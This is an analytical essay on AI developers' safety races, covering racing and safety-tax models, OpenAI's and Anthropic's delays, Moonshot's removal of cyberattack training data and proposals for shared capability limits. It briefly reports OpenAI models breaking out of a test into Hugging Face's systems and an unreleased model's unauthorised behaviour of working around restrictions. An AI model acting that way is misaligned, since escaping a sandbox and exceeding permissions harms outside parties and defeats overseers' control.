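Suppose two developers have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and both start out completely safe. Their scores (capability minus safety) are 0.5 and 0.2, so the stronger one wins. The weaker one would get nothing, so it cuts its safety to 0.6, which raises its score to 0.6. The stronger one responds by cutting its safety to 0.8, for a score of 0.7, and the weaker one cuts again. This continues until the weaker developer has no safety left to cut and its score is 1.2. To stay ahead, the stronger one must then keep its safety just under 0.3, the size of its capability lead. It wins, but with about a 70% chance of a disaster that neither developer wanted.

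The race is less dangerous if a developer still benefits when it loses to a safe rival. If second place is worth half as much as winning, the weaker developer has less reason to undercut the leader on safety, and the leader can keep its own safety at 0.6.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also varied whether developers know everyone's capability, only their own, or no one's. The table gives the average risk of disaster in their model when only winning counts and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

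| Number of developers | Know no capabilities | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More developers make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. In this example, *n* developers who know no capabilities all choose a safety level of 2/*n*, while those who know only their own capability, *c*, choose *c*/*n*. This knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a developer that learns it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and stronger ones have to allow for this. When all capabilities are public, a leader that is only just ahead has to give up nearly all its safety. Large leads don't make up for this because a leader can't be more than completely safe, however far ahead it is.

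Later research partly conflicts with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result on information. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes research finding that making capabilities public usually reduces risk, except in a very rivalrous race where a developer can almost guarantee victory by cutting corners. Their model is close to that exception, because a developer with even a slightly higher score wins everything. Whether publishing capabilities is dangerous therefore depends on how much a small advantage is worth.

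*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which rival developers race rather than slow down, however large the potential catastrophe is. They race because a developer loses by coming second, and one that waits still suffers from a disaster that its rival causes.

### How a lead makes safety cheaper

In Jensen and colleagues' model, better performance makes winning more likely but never certain. With two developers, the first one's chance of winning is

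p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

where *p* is performance. Suppose a developer moves computing power from performance to safety, and its performance falls by 10%. The table shows what this does to its chance of winning, depending on where it started.

| Starting position | Chance before | Chance after | Share of its chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine times the rival's performance | 90% | 89.0% | 1.1% |
| Level with the rival | 50% | 47.4% | 5.3% |
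| A ninth of the rival's performance | 10% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The same sacrifice for safety reduces the leader's chance of winning by a very small share, and reduces the chance of a developer far behind by a share about eight times as large. A lead therefore makes it easier for the leader to invest in safety, but it also gives the other developer more reason to cut corners.

Safety may also become harder as models improve. Jensen and colleagues write the odds of avoiding a disaster as

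A × (computing spent on safety)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

*A* measures how productive safety work is, *α* how quickly safety improves with more computing, and *θ* how much harder a system is to keep safe as its performance improves. A high *θ* means a large "safety tax". Suppose safety work and performance both grow with the square root of computing, and a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster (odds of 4 to 1). If the developer doubles its computing for both, the chance rises to 85% when *θ* is 0, stays the same when *θ* is 1, and falls to 74% when *θ* is 2. Cheaper computing therefore makes AI safer only if the safety tax is low.

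In the model, a very large subsidy for one developer makes the race safe, because the others can't compete and the winner can spend freely on safety. But a modest subsidy for a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival can increase the risk, since the rival may respond by investing less in safety. Subsidising the more productive developer is better when the safety tax is high, but when the tax is low, subsidising the less productive one can be better because it narrows the gap between them.

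Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many chosen values but did not prove that these results hold in general. Nobody has measured *θ* for current AI systems, and the model leaves out other harms that a near-monopoly could cause.

### When customers pay for safety

The racing model assumes that safety always makes a developer less competitive, but customers who value safety would offset some of that loss. Suppose each unit of safety wins back half a unit of score, so that the score is c − 0.5s. The leader in the earlier example, with its lead of 0.3, can then choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3 without falling behind. If each unit of safety wins back more than one unit of score, every developer chooses complete safety and the race is harmless. Jensen and colleagues make the same point with self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they performed well but weren't safe.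 The safety tax for such products may be zero or even negative.

Other assumptions also fit the AI market badly. Many firms buy from several developers at once, so the winner doesn't take the whole market. Developers also compete repeatedly, so one that causes a scandal may do worse with its next model. And most failures don't harm everyone equally. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the incident disrupted OpenAI's own training schedule.

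These corrections apply mainly to harm that customers notice and suffer themselves. As with certificates, buyers have little reason to pay for safety measures that protect only outsiders, such as making an AI model less useful to terrorists. The racing model therefore fits the most serious risks better than it fits everyday mistakes.

### OpenAI's delays

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against the model's unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases.

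This looks like a safety tax, because the persistence that makes an agent useful also makes it more likely to work around a restriction. But OpenAI may also have been protecting its sales, since few companies would want an agent that does things they haven't authorised. It had political reasons for caution too. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and two months after the Hugging Face breach.

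The delay probably cost OpenAI fewer sales than it would have at another time, because the company already couldn't serve everyone who wanted its current model, Astra. In September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was using up its computing power, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

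OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which it said came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The company gave no figure, and it was arguing for shared rules, so it had a reason to emphasise the cost. The Ramp payment records offer a rough check. The share of businesses paying Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival among business customers, rose by 1.1 percentage points in July alone but by only 1.3 points between July and October. If OpenAI's slowdown had driven many customers away, Anthropic should have gained faster. However, businesses that already paid both companies could have moved spending without affecting this share, and the effect of a pause in training may appear only months later, when the next model is late or weaker than it would have been.

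Anthropic's behaviour only partly fits the racing model. In August, when OpenAI slowed down, Anthropic said it had no need to do the same. But it later delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks, and said that no safety incident had prompted this, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026). In a strict winner-takes-all race, only a developer with a comfortable lead could delay that long without hurting its chances of winning. Anthropic may have believed it had such a lead, or expected six weeks to matter less than the racing model implies.

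### Moonshot's missing cyberattack data

The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up some of its model's hacking ability rather than time. Before releasing the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of tasks in Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material included. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

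The cuts roughly doubled the share of tasks the model couldn't solve, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points), so the released model is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3. The cuts were still a real change for Moonshot. The Decoder reports that when British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't block offensive hacking requests at all. Leaving material out of training also makes more sense for an open-weight model than adding a filter, because users can remove a filter. They could still train the ability back in, but this takes skill and money.

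Cutting K3.1 Pro's hacking ability doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot much. The model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. On 3 December it led all open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Most buyers of a coding model had little reason to mind the cuts because they don't need it to attack software. A coding score for the version without the cuts would show more directly how much coding ability they lost. Security companies may have lost more, and some could prefer DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test.

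Moonshot's motives may have been partly legal. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that a week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. The company was also under pressure from Washington, which had accused it of using banned chips.

Moonshot described its aim as not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Whether a model meets this standard depends on what rivals have released. With DeepSeek's model at 85.7%, a score of 81% leaves the frontier for open models where it was, while 90.5% would have moved it. If a rival released a model that scored 95%, Moonshot could release one at 94% and still meet its aim. Such a rule is easy to follow because it never requires a developer to fall far behind, but it offers no protection once one competitor ignores it.

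### What a safety reputation earns

Developers increasingly present safety as good for business. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes for OpenAI that a technical lead "will matter little" if people don't trust AI enough to adopt it. This is plausible for large companies that want agents to handle payments or customer records, because one serious failure could outweigh years of savings. But Lehane is OpenAI's chief lobbyist and offers no sales figures to support the claim.

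Anthropic, which has built its public image around safety, shows that a developer that invests in safety can prosper. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it when it filed to go public in October 2026, and that its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive $3.9 billion. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but from a very high rate.

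Customers may have chosen Anthropic for capability rather than safety, because its models are also among the best at coding. On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic earned its largest shares of spending in coding and other work where mistakes are expensive. Those customers are paying for reliability. Safety research may improve reliability, but customers can also judge it by trying the model. The executives who explained their switch to Chinese models talked mostly about price. To separate demand for safety from demand for capability, researchers could ask purchasing managers to choose between equally capable models that differ in price and safety record.

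Anthropic's statements to investors support both views. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing also lists the reputation of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a risk, which suggests that the company thinks reputation has financial value. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to improve its own AI, and that it wouldn't slow development unilaterally. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates how much the company is willing to give up for safety.

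Companies list many remote dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning about catastrophe is weak evidence of what Anthropic expects. The statement about losing to rivals is stronger evidence because it describes the company's plan. It also matches the racing model, in which a developer that worries about disaster keeps going because stopping alone would only let someone else win. Anthropic's computing commitments, which Mowshowitz puts at about $800 billion, add to the pressure to keep going. The company must pay for that capacity even if it delays a model, although it can use some of the capacity to serve customers in the meantime.

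Cheap rivals do avoid some safety costs, but these costs explain little of their price advantage. In the Menlo report, prices averaged $0.70 per million tokens for closed models and $0.13 for open-weight ones. If prices followed computing costs exactly and all closed models carried OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead, removing that overhead would cut their average price to about $0.58, closing about a fifth of the gap. In practice it would close less, since OpenAI monitors only some of its work at that cost and doesn't bill customers for it. A developer that dropped monitoring to compete with DeepSeek on price would still charge far more.

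### Where shared limits would help

Developers might invest more in safety if their rivals had to do the same. Suppose two equal developers each earn $5 billion a year before safety costs, and a safeguard costs $1 billion. A developer that skips the safeguard costs itself and its rival an expected $0.8 billion each, because a scandal would put customers off AI in general. If only one developer uses the safeguard, its products arrive later and it loses customers worth $1.5 billion in profit to the other.

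| Who uses the safeguard | Developer A earns | Developer B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Only A | $1.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Neither | $3.4 billion | $3.4 billion |

Each developer earns more by skipping the safeguard, whatever the other does, so neither uses it, even though both would be better off if both did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a binding agreement would solve it. Each developer would use the safeguard without an agreement if customers favoured the careful developer and added more than $200 million to its profit, instead of reducing that profit by $1.5 billion.

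In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and loosen it as safety methods improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, argue that common rules would keep careful developers from falling behind competitors, which is the problem shown in the table. Hours before the proposal, Amodei had called for a law to slow the most advanced AI development.

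The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In the example, a developer gains $1.7 billion by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. If inspectors had a 50% chance of detecting the violation, the penalty would have to exceed $3.4 billion to deter it. Without inspections, a promise would barely change the original incentive. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* expresses doubt that the leading developers can agree at all.

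Voluntary standards can be fragile. In April 2025, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Such a clause might deter a rival that wants high standards to last from cutting corners, since its advantage would be brief. But it also means that one careless developer could lower everyone's standards.

Measurement is another difficulty. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely continuations, so lower is better. According to 凤凰网, Pachocki accepts that scores are hard to compare between developers and miss much of what models gain from reasoning step by step. A developer could therefore stay within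 a perplexity limit and work on improving its models' reasoning instead. If the scores were published, developers would also learn how close their rivals are. That knowledge makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model but usually safer in the later work.

Limits also constrain only the developers they cover. Lehane wants mandatory American safety rules to apply to the few companies with the most capable systems, and argues that open models compete mostly on cost and control rather than capability. Limiting the rules to those companies would spare small developers a large fixed cost. But if the leaders have to stop at a threshold, developers outside the agreement can catch up, and a limit that excluded Moonshot and DeepSeek would last only while they remained behind. Lehane accepts that international standards will also be needed.

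A cap on capability could increase the pressure to cut some safety spending. Developers that can't compete by building a more capable model will compete harder on price, and monitoring that adds 20% to computing costs is an obvious cut. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards at each threshold would prevent this only if someone kept checking the safeguards after the model went on sale.
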